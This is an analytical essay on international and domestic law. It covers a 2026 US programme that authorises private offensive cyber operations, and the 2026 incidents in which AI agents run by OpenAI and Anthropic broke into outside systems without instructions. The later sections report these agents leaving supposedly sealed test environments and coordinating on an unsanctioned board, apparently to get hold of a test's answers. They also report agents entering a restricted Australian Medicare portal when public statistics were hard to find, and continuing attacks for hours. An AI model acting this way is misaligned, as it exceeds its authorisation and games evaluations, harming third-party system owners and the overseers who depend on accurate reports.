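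The accumulation doctrine may be unnecessary for some AI-enabled campaigns. If one person tells an agent to steal from every customer of a software company, the 200 resulting thefts are more naturally treated as one operation than as 200 events. Accumulation matters more when the same gang launches separate attacks over several months.

States that accept self-defence against private groups could also apply the doctrine to a gang with no state behind it, if the total harm were grave enough. Repeated thefts of money do not amount to an armed attack, however large the sum, because self-defence is permitted only against violence or something comparable to it. Deaths across many hospitals would make a stronger case. Even then, the legality of using force in the gang's host country would depend on the disputed "unwilling or unable" doctrine, and cooperation with the police there might make force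 unnecessary.

Accumulation is more useful in a claim that the host state failed to stop the gang, because the victim does not have to attribute the attacks. Suppose State A sends State B evidence tracing each of the 400 clinic attacks to the same rented servers. One locked clinic might not be serious enough to trigger a duty of due diligence, but hundreds probably would be. The claim still depends on whether due diligence binds states in cyberspace, and it would support a demand that State B shut down the servers, not a military strike.

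## United States authorisation of private cyber operations, 2025–2026

In August 2026 the United States adopted a programme in which private American companies break into foreign criminals' computers on the government's behalf. The programme is a way to act against ransomware and fraud gangs whose host countries will not help, since police cooperation does little against them. Governments that use hackers usually deny controlling them, but the United States announced in advance that it would control these operations.

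### From letters of marque to a contractor programme

The idea of authorising private cyber operations began as a revival of privateering. Defense One (2025) recounts that Trump administration officials and companies had discussed whether privateering contracts could be a model for private hacking against China. On 15 August 2025, Representative David Schweikert introduced H.R. 4988, the *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill would let the President commission "privately armed and equipped persons and entities" to seize people and property abroad that the President determines belong to a criminal enterprise involved in cybercrime. A "criminal enterprise" can be a foreign government. The bill requires a bond but has no clause on who keeps the seized property or which court corrects mistakes.

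Rep. David Schweikert's office argued in *Schweikert Introduces Cybercrime Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act* (2025) that existing tools were "failing to keep pace" with criminal syndicates. His bill extends well beyond hacking to seizing suspects abroad. If private agents did this without the other country's consent, they would violate its sovereignty on the United States' behalf, even if the suspect was guilty. Congress had taken no action on the bill by early March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits*.

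The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), published on 6 March, promises to "unleash the private sector" with incentives to find and disrupt adversaries' networks. It does not explain what the incentives would be or how far companies could go, and many readers suspected a return to letters of marque.

Officials denied it later that month, as The Record's *White House pours cold water on cyber ‘letters of marque’ speculation* reported. Thomas Lind, an adviser to the national cyber director, told a conference in Prague, "We're not interested in fighting pirates with pirates". The director, Sean Cairncross, said the administration was not talking about companies engaging in offensive campaigns, and that it wanted them to share what they could see of attackers' activity. The August programme is consistent with Lind's denial of letters of marque but hard to reconcile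 with Cairncross's statement.

Congress was meanwhile considering a military version. On 12 June the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18–9 to advance its annual defence bill, MeriTalk reported. The bill included a pilot in which contractors would break into foreign systems from their own infrastructure, under the operational direction of US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. They could gain and maintain access but not damage or disrupt anything. At present contractors may supply hacking tools, but only uniformed personnel use them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Contractors at the Keyboard?* (2026). The Senate's motion to take up the bill was withdrawn on 23 July, according to BillTrack50.

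On 15 July, Senator Mike Lee introduced a second privateering bill, the *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act*. *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (Sen. Mike Lee's office, 2026) quotes him describing it as stealing from America's enemies and "splitting the profits with the federal government". Four weeks later, President Trump signed a memorandum that relies on law enforcement powers instead and never mentions letters of marque or prizes (Hardy, *Missed the Marque*, 2026).

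### What the memorandum allows

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), signed on 12 August, puts the programme under the National Coordination Center, part of a homeland security task force. Two executive directors run it, one each from the Department of Justice and the Department of Homeland Security.

Only private American companies may take part, and each needs a contract with one of the two departments. Officials must vet each company's staff, premises, technical skill and record in cyber operations, and review the company at least once a year. The departments may also require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks its contract.

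The memorandum permits two kinds of operation:

- A **cyber surveillance operation** secretly enters a system without the owner's permission to collect information, including information for a later attack. It may involve temporary disruption, provided that nobody intends physical effects or a loss of usability.
- A **cyber effects operation** manipulates, disrupts, degrades or destroys computer systems, the data on them or the infrastructure they control.

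The targets must be foreign groups that commit cyber-enabled crime against the US government, American people or companies, or US interests. Groups that are an institutional part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction cannot be targeted. Officials are to assume that a group is neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise.

Hardy criticises the programme for excluding the state-linked hackers who do the most damage. The exclusion does cover a unit like Sandworm, if it belongs to Russian military intelligence as US prosecutors say, but many groups with looser ties remain eligible targets because of the word "wholly". A gang that takes orders from an intelligence service for one attack in ten would still be eligible, even though international law might treat that one attack as the foreign state's own act.

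An operation would go through these steps:

1. A company receives information about a threat from a business or a government agency with which it has a commercial agreement. It must disclose all such agreements to the Center.
2. The company proposes an operation, using a standard template.
3. Officials check that the target is eligible and that the operation would not interfere with the work of the military, diplomats or intelligence agencies. If the operation raises questions under US or international law, the Justice Department reviews it, and the government obtains a court's permission where the law requires one.
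4. The executive directors review the proposal and give the company written approval and direction.
5. The company carries out the operation and reports on it.

The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. The memorandum calls these "Critical Outcomes". This limit still permits a great deal of harm, since deleting a foreign company's records or taking its website offline for a month would probably not be a Critical Outcome. The limit applies only to the two directors, and the published text does not settle whether a more senior official could approve an operation likely to have a Critical Outcome.

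If a company discovers that it has gone beyond an approved operation, it must stop, limit the intrusion on anyone it should not have targeted and notify the Center immediately. The Center then informs the Justice Department. The memorandum's three examples all concern Americans or computers in the United States, but the duty is broad enough to cover a mistake abroad. A company must also notify the Center if it reasonably believes that an approved operation may cause a Critical Outcome. The text does not expressly require the company to stop in that case, which is strange because lives may be at risk. The memorandum also does not require anyone to warn the country where the damage occurs.

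The directors had until 11 October to write detailed procedures. On 15 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still working to fill the leadership posts and had not resolved how to pay or protect participating companies.

### AI agents in an approved operation

The memorandum does not mention AI agents, and neither does the accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). The nearest reference is an instruction for the Center to use automation to streamline parts of the programme. A classified annex covers the workflow and the choice of targets, and may also address AI.

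The published definitions do not prevent a company from using an AI agent, because they describe what an operation does to a computer, regardless of who or what enters the commands. Written approval is more difficult, because it works best when the directors know what they are approving. They might authorise an agent to disable three listed servers, or to disrupt a gang's "payment infrastructure" and find the servers itself. The second approval would let the software choose whose computers to attack.

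The duty to stop also depends on the company noticing a problem. An agent could move from an approved server to a hospital's network and lock it within minutes, before an employee looks at the logs. An approval for an AI agent should therefore at least list the networks it may enter, set an expiry time and require the company to be able to shut the agent down. In Breaking Defense's *SASC advances provision to allow contractor cyber operations* (2026), a former military cyber commander said that oversight of the Senate pilot would need considerable attention from humans, not AI.

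### Whose operation is it?

Suppose a participating company disables a fraud gang's rented server in State C. The directors' written approval is the conduct of a state organ, so it is attributable to the United States under Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility. But the company carried out the break-in, so State C can attribute that act to the United States only under Article 5, which covers private bodies with governmental authority, or Article 8, which covers private conduct that a state instructs, directs or controls.

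The programme fits Article 8 almost exactly. Victims of other proxies have had to infer a government's role from indirect evidence, but here the company may not act until officials have approved the particular operation and told it what to do. That would satisfy even the strict effective control test. The fact sheet describes the operations as being under the "direction, control, and authority of the U.S. Government". The law firm WilmerHale (2026) observes that nearly every part of the programme depends on government contracts, approval and control, and doubts that it authorises private offensive operations in the usual sense.

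It is less certain that Article 5 applies. Breaking into suspects' computers is police work, and the programme lets companies do it. However, Article 5 requires the state's law to give the company public authority, and the memorandum seems worded to avoid this. It describes every operation as the government's own, carried out under government powers. It is also debatable whether a presidential memorandum and a contract amount to a grant of authority by law. A statute on letters of marque would satisfy Article 5 much more clearly, because Congress would be empowering private people to seize foreign property.

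State C would still have to prove that the break-in was part of the programme. Although the memorandum is public, the approvals are not, and surveillance operations are meant to go undetected. If investigators traced the intrusion to a participating company, though, the United States would undermine that company's domestic legal defence by denying involvement. The programme relies on the law enforcement exception in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and according to Hardy, no court has tested whether that exception covers a private company working for the government. The company would argue that officials controlled what it did, and the United States would contradict that argument if it told State C that they had not.

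The Senate pilot would raise fewer doubts because contractors would work under military direction throughout. If soldiers later used a contractor's access to destroy a system, the destruction would be the armed forces' own act under Article 4.

### When the company or its agent goes too far

Authorisation does not make the United States responsible for everything a company does. Article 7, which covers bodies with governmental authority that exceed their powers, is stricter on the state than the Article 8 rule on acts incidental to a mission. US responsibility can therefore depend on whether the company acts under the memorandum or a statutory letter of marque.

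| What happens | Under the memorandum (Article 8) | Under a statutory letter of marque (Articles 5 and 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The company's agent disables the approved server and spreads to a clinic on the same network | Probably attributable to the United States | Attributable |
| The company attacks a second gang, which officials had refused to approve | Probably not attributable | Probably attributable, if it acted under its commission |
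| An employee secretly uses the company's access to steal cryptocurrency for personal gain | Not attributable | Probably not attributable, because the theft is private |

The first row follows from the *Tallinn Manual* example of malware that spreads to a third state. The agent reached the clinic while carrying out an operation the United States had ordered, so an instruction to avoid medical networks would not change the result.

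The memorandum gives officials much more control than a letter of marque would, but it may leave the United States responsible for less when a company disobeys instructions (second row). Closer supervision should make disobedience rarer, but a victim of it would be better off if Congress had given the company a commission. This difference disappears if the memorandum and contract amount to a grant of public authority.

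Once a company reports that its agent is inside a clinic's network, US officials know of the danger and have the contractual power to act. If they let the agent continue because it is gathering useful intelligence, the intrusion becomes much easier to attribute to the United States, whatever the original approval covered. Staying silent would also be hard to defend under the *Corfu Channel* duty to warn. The United States does not accept a binding duty of due diligence in cyberspace, but a government that selected the company and received its report is in a much weaker position than one that merely hosts a criminal's server.

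### How close is this to a letter of marque?

Press coverage called the participants "cyber privateers". The table compares the memorandum with the US privateering system of 1812 and with Lee's bill, which follows the 1812 system more closely than the memorandum does.

| | Letter of marque, 1812 | Memorandum, 2026 | Lee's bill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing authority | The President, under an Act of Congress | Justice and Homeland Security officials, under a presidential memorandum | The President or a delegate, under an Act of Congress |
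| Payment | A share of the captured ship and cargo | Not specified | Bounties, and apparently a share of recovered assets |
| Supervision | A bond, and a journal examined after the voyage | Written approval of each operation, reports and possibly a bond | A bond, and a log that the holder must keep for five years |
| Review by a court | A prize court ruled on each capture | Permission in advance where other law requires it | No lawsuits over acts the letter expressly authorises |

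Lee's bill and the memorandum differ most clearly on payment. The bill is meant to recreate the privateers' profit motive. The President could require holders to give up to 15% of what they recover to fund bounties, but the bill does not make clear how the rest would be divided between them and the victims of the original crime. Under the memorandum, a company cannot count on any share of what is recovered. That may make it harder to recruit good companies, as Hardy argues, but it also removes a reason to attack the richest target instead of the most dangerous one.

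The memorandum provides stronger supervision before an attack than the 1812 privateering system did, but weaker safeguards afterwards. The owner of a wrongly disabled server has no equivalent of the prize court, and the memorandum expressly creates no rights enforceable against the United States. Unlike the privateers' bond, which covered damage to victims, the new bond penalises a company for breaking its contract, and the text has no provision for paying the money to a foreign victim.

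By this comparison, the participants are closer to police contractors than to privateers. The Declaration of Paris therefore has little relevance, and the United States never joined it in any case.

### The dispute over private operators

Supporters mainly argue that companies would add capacity the government lacks. The fact sheet reports that American consumers lost more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Tom Uren, whom Hardy quotes, calls the memorandum "unexpectedly measured" and argues that companies could fill a gap, because the Federal Bureau of Investigation can pursue only the most important groups while the military and the National Security Agency have other priorities.

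The case for the Senate pilot is similar but concerns China, which some experts believe has ten times as many cyber personnel. Gaining access to a well-defended network can take months or years. Herbert Lin of Stanford University told Breaking Defense that Cyber Command could not penetrate every system a president might one day want to attack. Charlie Moore, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command, added that contractors working on their own infrastructure could use a new tool immediately, without waiting for the military to buy it.

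Critics worry first that companies will target the wrong people. In *Is “Hackback” Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?*, the security expert Schneier (2026) argues against private retaliation, noting that a computer that appears to be attacking may itself be under a criminal's control, which makes its owner another victim. He wrote in April, before the memorandum, and his comparison with lynch mobs does not fit a programme in which officials approve each operation. But their approval does not improve the technical evidence. The company that identifies the culprit may also hope to win the work, so officials have good reason to check its evidence independently.

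Gary Brown, formerly the senior legal counsel at Cyber Command, also objected that the Senate pilot could make companies lawful military targets if they run operations from their own computers, and that it could weaken the American position that civilian infrastructure deserves protection. The first danger arises only in an armed conflict, but it is serious then because a data centre used for operations may also serve ordinary customers. Kurt Sanger, another former Cyber Command lawyer, was less concerned. He compared secret access to unlocking a door without permission, a minor trespass rather than a burglary. That comparison suits the pilot better than the White House programme, under which a company may also destroy what it finds.

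The think tank CSIS concludes in *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* that the memorandum lacks details that will determine whether the effort succeeds. Until the government publishes its procedures, the case for the programme depends on how carefully two officials will review proposals that outsiders cannot see.

### What State C could lawfully do

Before responding, State C has to show a breach as well as attribution. If the company only copied data from the gang's server, many governments would treat the operation as espionage and see no breach. State C has a stronger claim if the company disabled the server, particularly if the server also ran a local company's payroll. State C could also argue that the United States was enforcing its criminal law on State C's territory, interfering with a function that belongs to State C's own police. The memorandum supports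 this argument by describing the operations as part of federal law enforcement, which is also the legal basis that protects the company in an American court.

The simplest US defence would be that State C had consented. The memorandum requires operations to respect US international obligations, but its published text does not require the host country's permission. Without consent, the United States would have trouble justifying the operation as a countermeasure, because the programme targets groups that mostly act for themselves, not states. It could accuse State C of failing to stop the gang, but that would contradict its own position on due diligence in cyberspace. A plea of necessity would not cover ordinary fraud, but it might work if the gang was about to shut down several hospitals and nothing else could stop it in time.

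If the operation was unlawful, State C could demand that the United States stop and pay for the damage. It could also expel diplomats or bar the company from public contracts, unless a treaty forbids this. Subject to the usual conditions, it could take countermeasures, such as temporarily disrupting the servers the company was still using to run the operation. It could not use force unless the operation had gone so wrong that it amounted to an armed attack.

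State C could also prosecute the company's employees under its own hacking laws. The United States might claim that they have the immunity officials often enjoy for official acts, but it is uncertain whether a foreign court would extend this to contractors. The protection from lawsuits in Lee's bill would not bind that court. An employee named in an arrest warrant might have to avoid travelling to State C or to any country that would extradite them there.

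## Company AI agents that attacked without instructions, 2026

Under the US contractor programme, officials must approve an operation before a company breaks into a foreign computer. In several 2026 incidents, however, AI agents broke into outside systems although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI and Anthropic, which ran the agents, were mostly training or testing them at the time. In one case, OpenAI did not notice the intrusion for almost eight weeks.

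### What the agents did

In May, a group of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki. The incident stayed secret for weeks, according to Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026), and it led OpenAI to admit that it needed to report such incidents better.

The largest known attack hit Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. According to *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice* (Rutherford, 2026), Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents on 13 July, after four and a half days and more than 17,600 automated attacks. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) notes that no human had directly instructed the agents to break in. OpenAI did not confirm its role until five days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

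In August, the evaluation group METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, which found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI scored a test. Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* described the episode as an attempt to steal the test's answers.

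Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had entered the production systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that Anthropic has not named the organisations. Cory Alpert writes for the Lowy Institute that some attacks by Anthropic's agents continued for hours after the company's logs showed that the target was outside their instructions.

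In the Australian case, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release. According to the company statement reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), one task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics. When it had trouble finding them, it entered a non-public part of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website about Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it read internal files and wrote files to the server. OpenAI and the Australian government have found no evidence that it opened anyone's medical records.

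The dates below come mainly from *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on documents the government tabled in parliament, and *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The model enters the portal (early on 19 June in Australia) |
| 11 August | OpenAI finds the intrusion while reviewing old training and test runs |
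| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge, keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and report it to the national cyber security centre |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
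| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the intrusion in New York |

OpenAI took 54 days to notice the intrusion and another 30 to tell Australia. It said it had wanted to give the government a full account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

The same review found activity at three other Australian bodies, most of it less serious. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, for example, agents tried and failed to bypass access controls, and the statistics they downloaded appear to have been public.

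### Was the Medicare intrusion an act of the United States?

The Medicare case is the best test of state responsibility because a company's agent entered a foreign government's system. Hugging Face is itself an American company, so the attack on it raises few questions between states.

| Rule in the Articles | What Australia would have to show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | OpenAI is a US state organ, in law or in fact | Fails |
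| Article 5 | US law gave OpenAI governmental authority, and it was using that authority | Fails |
| Article 7 | An organ or an Article 5 body exceeded its powers | Fails, because OpenAI is neither |
| Article 8 | US officials instructed, directed or controlled the operation | Fails on the public evidence |
| Article 9 | OpenAI performed public functions because the authorities were absent | Fails |
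| Article 11 | The United States acknowledged and adopted the intrusion as its own | Fails so far |

Articles 6 and 10, on borrowed organs and successful rebels, have no connection to the facts.

OpenAI could be a de facto organ of the United States only if it depended completely on the US government. It is a private company that chooses its own research, and selling services to government departments would not change that. Article 5 does not apply because looking up the cost of skin medicines is not a public function. The White House's contractor programme does not help Australia's case either, because it began in August, after the intrusion.

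The intrusion does not become a state's responsibility under Article 7 merely because a private company's model did something its developer had not authorised. If a US government laboratory had run the same model on the same task, the intrusion would have been an act of the United States under Article 4, and the researchers' surprise would have been no defence.

Article 8 is the most plausible route to attribution, but there is no sign of official involvement. Alpert sees no suggestion that the US government ordered the intrusion. Albanese assumed that OpenAI had commercial reasons for its research, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI's agents also tried to break into the US Department of Education's website over the summer. That is some evidence against a government plan, although an agency running a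 secret operation might not know what the company's other agents were doing.

Australia might argue that the US government has enough power over AI companies to count as controlling them. In July, a US directive on foreign users led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. QUT's *The US government can shut off access to AI at will* explains that Anthropic knew where its users were but not their citizenship, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone. This shows that the government can stop a company from offering a model, but not that it ran any particular operation. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice refused to treat potential control over the contras as control over their abuses.

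Article 11 would apply only if US officials went well beyond defending an American company. If a US intelligence agency had obtained the Medicare files from OpenAI, announced that the United States stood behind the intrusion and refused to return the files, Australia could have argued that the United States had adopted at least the continued possession of them. Nothing like this happened. A claim of complicity under Article 16 fails because no other state committed a wrongful act for the United States to assist.

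The result would be different under a treaty that made states responsible for agents that frontier developers run themselves. Australia would not have to prove official involvement, because a frontier developer ran this agent itself. Australia would still have to prove a breach of an international obligation, and governments disagree about whether an intrusion without damage violates sovereignty.

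### What Washington knew and could have required

Australia could also argue that the United States breached its own duty of due diligence. This claim depends heavily on what US officials knew and when they knew it.

Before 18 June, the government had little specific warning. Stone cites New York Times reporting that OpenAI employees had complained months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not monitoring its tests properly, and that the company ignored them. But these complaints were internal, and no published account shows that they reached the government. The attacks on Hugging Face and on Anthropic's three victims came to light only in July. Australia would have to rely on constructive knowledge, arguing that a reasonable regulator would have asked how companies tested models with hacking skills on the live internet. That argument has some merit, but it requires more foresight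 than most governments showed in early 2026.

Between 18 June and 11 August, OpenAI itself had not noticed the intrusion, so officials had nothing to stop.

The most important period is the month after 11 August, when OpenAI knew of the intrusion but Australia did not. If US officials also knew, Australia could invoke the duty to warn from the *Corfu Channel* case, and they could have given that warning in one phone call. But the public record does not establish when US officials learned of the intrusion. Australian investigators would have to ask the United States, which would have no general duty to answer.

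After the incidents, OpenAI blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned and gave models stored copies of web pages instead. It also said that its current monitoring would have detected the activity in Australia and alerted staff. OpenAI introduced these precautions within months and continued its research, so a US regulator could probably have required them earlier. The regulator could also have set a deadline for telling victims.

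The US government might argue that it had no legal power to inspect a private company's internal tests. The *Alabama* arbitrators rejected a similar excuse from Britain. The July directive is weak evidence that the government did have this power, because it relied on export controls and concerned foreigners' access to models.

Even so, the claim would probably fail. The United States denies that due diligence binds states in cyberspace. The harm was also modest. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public. If the United States had notified Australia earlier, Australia could have fixed the weakness sooner, but the intrusion would still have happened. Australia would have a much better claim over a future intrusion that caused serious damage, especially if the company had gone back to testing agents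 on the live internet and US officials knew it.

### How Australia responded

Without a wrongful act by the United States, Australia could not take countermeasures. Self-defence was not available either, and the plea of necessity did not apply because the danger had passed by the time officials heard of it. Australia could still investigate, prosecute or sue OpenAI, change its own law, and ask the United States for help or information. It could also have excluded the company from government contracts, subject to Australia's trade agreements.

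The government treated the matter as one between itself and the company. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Albanese phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and told him that it had taken "way too long" to notify Australia. He announced a taskforce under his department, referred the incident to a parliamentary committee on AI, and sought urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to involve the federal police. Services Australia closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. The inquiry would also examine why Australian agencies had missed the intrusion. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

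The Australian government's tone softened within a week. Albanese at first promised "legal consequences", according to Hall's *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*. On 28 September OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help develop ways for developers and governments to disclose and respond to such incidents. Albanese replied that OpenAI had been constructive and open since the government revealed the breach, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). The company also agreed to send its chief strategy officer to the parliamentary inquiry.

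No Australian official appears to have publicly described the intrusion as a matter of international law. Albanese had an obvious opportunity to do so when he announced it during the UN General Assembly, on the same day that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council (ABC News, *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says*, 2026). He called for Australian standards and accused OpenAI, not the United States, of acting too slowly.

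The incident adds almost nothing to state practice on whether an unintended intrusion violates sovereignty. A government has little reason to invoke sovereignty when it does not think another state was responsible, so Australia's response does not show that it regards such intrusions as lawful between states. The alliance with the United States probably also influenced its response. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whom Hall quotes, expected the two sides to resolve the matter because Australia wants OpenAI to operate there.

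### Hacking offences and intent

OpenAI's employees wanted the model to find some statistics but apparently did not want it to enter a restricted system, which makes prosecution difficult in both countries.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to obtain information by "intentionally" accessing a protected computer without authorisation, as Mondaq explains. Australia's Criminal Code has a similar offence of unauthorised access to restricted data, which requires that the defendant intend the access and know it is unauthorised.

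The Australian code also lets prosecutors prove that a company had the necessary intention by showing that it authorised or permitted the offence, including through a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated it. If OpenAI ignored its employees' warnings about monitoring, that would be relevant, but poor monitoring is different from tolerating break-ins. The prosecution would also have to prove that the company committed the physical act, normally through an employee, agent or officer, and "agent" here probably does not include software.

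Above the Law argued that OpenAI's own announcement about Hugging Face seemed to contain every element of a violation of the US statute. The acts themselves do fit, since a person who knowingly did the same things could go to prison, but it is much less clear whose intention would satisfy the statute. A developer may intend an agent to practise hacking inside a test environment without intending it to attack anyone outside.

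A company's state of mind can also change during an incident. In the attacks that Alpert describes, Anthropic's logs showed for hours that the agents were attacking the wrong target. If an employee had read those logs and let the agents continue, a prosecutor could argue that the rest of the attack was intentional. If nobody read them, the logs are evidence of carelessness.

In a pending American case, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company that knowingly lets its agent visit Amazon's website on behalf of users. Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated the federal statute and California's equivalent, partly because it continued after Amazon had objected, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap*. The case has gone to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. It may establish that using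 an agent is no defence for a company that knows what the agent is doing, but it will probably do little to clarify liability when an agent acts in ways its developer did not expect.

Ordinary users may also face the question of intent. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a man in Australia who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. The man wanted the place, but a prosecutor would have to show that he also intended the hacking.

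### Cybercrime treaties and reporting duties

The cybercrime treaties' rules on companies depend on the same offences. The Budapest Convention, which binds both Australia and the United States, requires its parties to make a company liable when someone in a leading position commits an offence for the company's benefit, or when that person's "lack of supervision or control" allows someone under the company's authority to do so.

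An AI developer's carelessness is not enough for liability under the second rule, which requires a human being to have committed an offence. The convention defines illegal access as intentional. The new UN Convention against Cybercrime also requires states to make companies liable for taking part in its offences. States can choose criminal, civil or administrative penalties, but there must still be an offence.

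The Budapest Convention may be more useful for gathering evidence. Its parties must help one another preserve and obtain computer data for criminal investigations. If Australian police opened an investigation, they could ask US authorities to secure OpenAI's logs and would not need to accuse the United States of any wrongdoing.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The takeover of a wiki might not qualify, because the Act defines a serious incident by outcomes such as death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act also excludes research and testing on models before their release, although not tests in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that this exclusion still covered an internal model when it reached someone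 else's server. The better view is that it did not, but the Act does not seem to have been written with this situation in mind.

Srinivasan (2026) identifies a related weakness in the Act, which divides duties between providers and deployers and fits poorly when an agent behaves in ways its original design did not anticipate. The EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires a first warning about significant incidents within 24 hours. That duty falls mainly on the organisation whose services are affected, which may be the last to learn of the incident.

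Stone argues that disclosure should be a legal duty for AI companies. The 30 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email strongly support this. The company already knew whose system the model had entered and could have sent a short preliminary warning before finishing its investigation.

### California's suit and the dispute over a legal gap

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

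A claim based on foreseeability avoids much of the problem of intent, because it depends on what OpenAI should have expected and done. California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, also prevents anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as Srinivasan explains. OpenAI can still argue that its safeguards were reasonable or that better ones would not have prevented the attack.

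The suit is also somewhat relevant to disputes between countries. California's officials count as organs of the United States under Article 4, so the United States could cite their laws and lawsuits if another country accused it of failing to regulate AI companies. A suit filed after the harm is weaker evidence of diligence than an inspection beforehand, but it gives companies a reason to take precautions.

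Several lawyers think existing law can deal with most of these cases. Ahmed Ghappour of New York Law School, quoted by Sumsub (2026), regards the models as "the company's tool" and expects the more interesting questions to concern negligence and product liability. Mallesons' *Agentic AI rogue agents real liability* says that in Australia, organisations will often be liable for what their AI agents do. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* adds that a victim can use court procedures to obtain a company's records, and may be able to sue for a serious invasion of privacy if the agent took personal data.

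By contrast, Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds fundamental gaps in liability, especially for model developers. According to MLex (2026), the legal scholar Wilf-Townsend thinks it makes sense for states to start investigations under flexible general laws, but calls it a mistake to conclude that specific AI laws are unnecessary.

Much of the disagreement is about who should pay when a company has been careful. The victim would bear the loss under negligence law, and the developer under strict liability. Several companies may also have to share responsibility, if one built the model, another adapted it and a third supplied the computers.

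Existing law seems adequate when a careless company causes measurable damage. It works less well for an incident like the one in Australia, where the main loss was the time officials spent finding out what had happened. Stone asked how much staff time the investigation had taken and what other work had to wait, and nobody could tell him. A court would find that loss hard to value. Private law also does little to make a company reveal an intrusion that its victim has not noticed, and a victim who does not know about an intrusion cannot sue over it. The lack of a criminal offence for a true accident is easier to defend, since criminal law normally punishes people for what they chose or recklessly risked.

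### Telling an accident from a state attack

Nobody noticed the intrusion in June, so Australia did not have to decide then whether a foreign state was attacking it. When Albanese announced the intrusion three months later, a reporter still asked whether a state was behind it. A government that detected a similar intrusion as it happened would face the same question with much less evidence.

Many of the usual signs of a state operation could also come from a company's test:

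| What the victim sees | Why it may suggest a state | Why it is weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of attempts over several days | A well-resourced attacker | Hugging Face saw this during OpenAI's test |
| Many attackers working together | A central command | METR found that OpenAI's agents had communicated without permission |
| Interest in government files | Espionage | The model in the Medicare portal was looking for figures on skin medicines |
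| Traffic from an AI company | Involvement of the company or its government | The company may be testing a model, or a foreign spy may be its customer |

The best evidence of an accident is the task that the agent received and the record of what it did next, both of which the company holds. Even with OpenAI's cooperation, Australian officials were not confident that they understood the agent's activity until the technical briefing, twelve days after the first email. The company's account also changed. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys, but in a later statement it listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. This may have been an honest correction, but it shows why a government should not rely on a company's first report.

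The attacker's nationality is not reliable evidence of whether an attack was deliberate. Alpert writes that if the company had been Russian or Chinese, Australia would "rightfully assume" that the intrusion was a deliberate political choice. That may be a prudent working assumption for defenders, but it does not justify countermeasures, because a Chinese company's agent can malfunction as easily as an American one's, and the same law of attribution applies to both.

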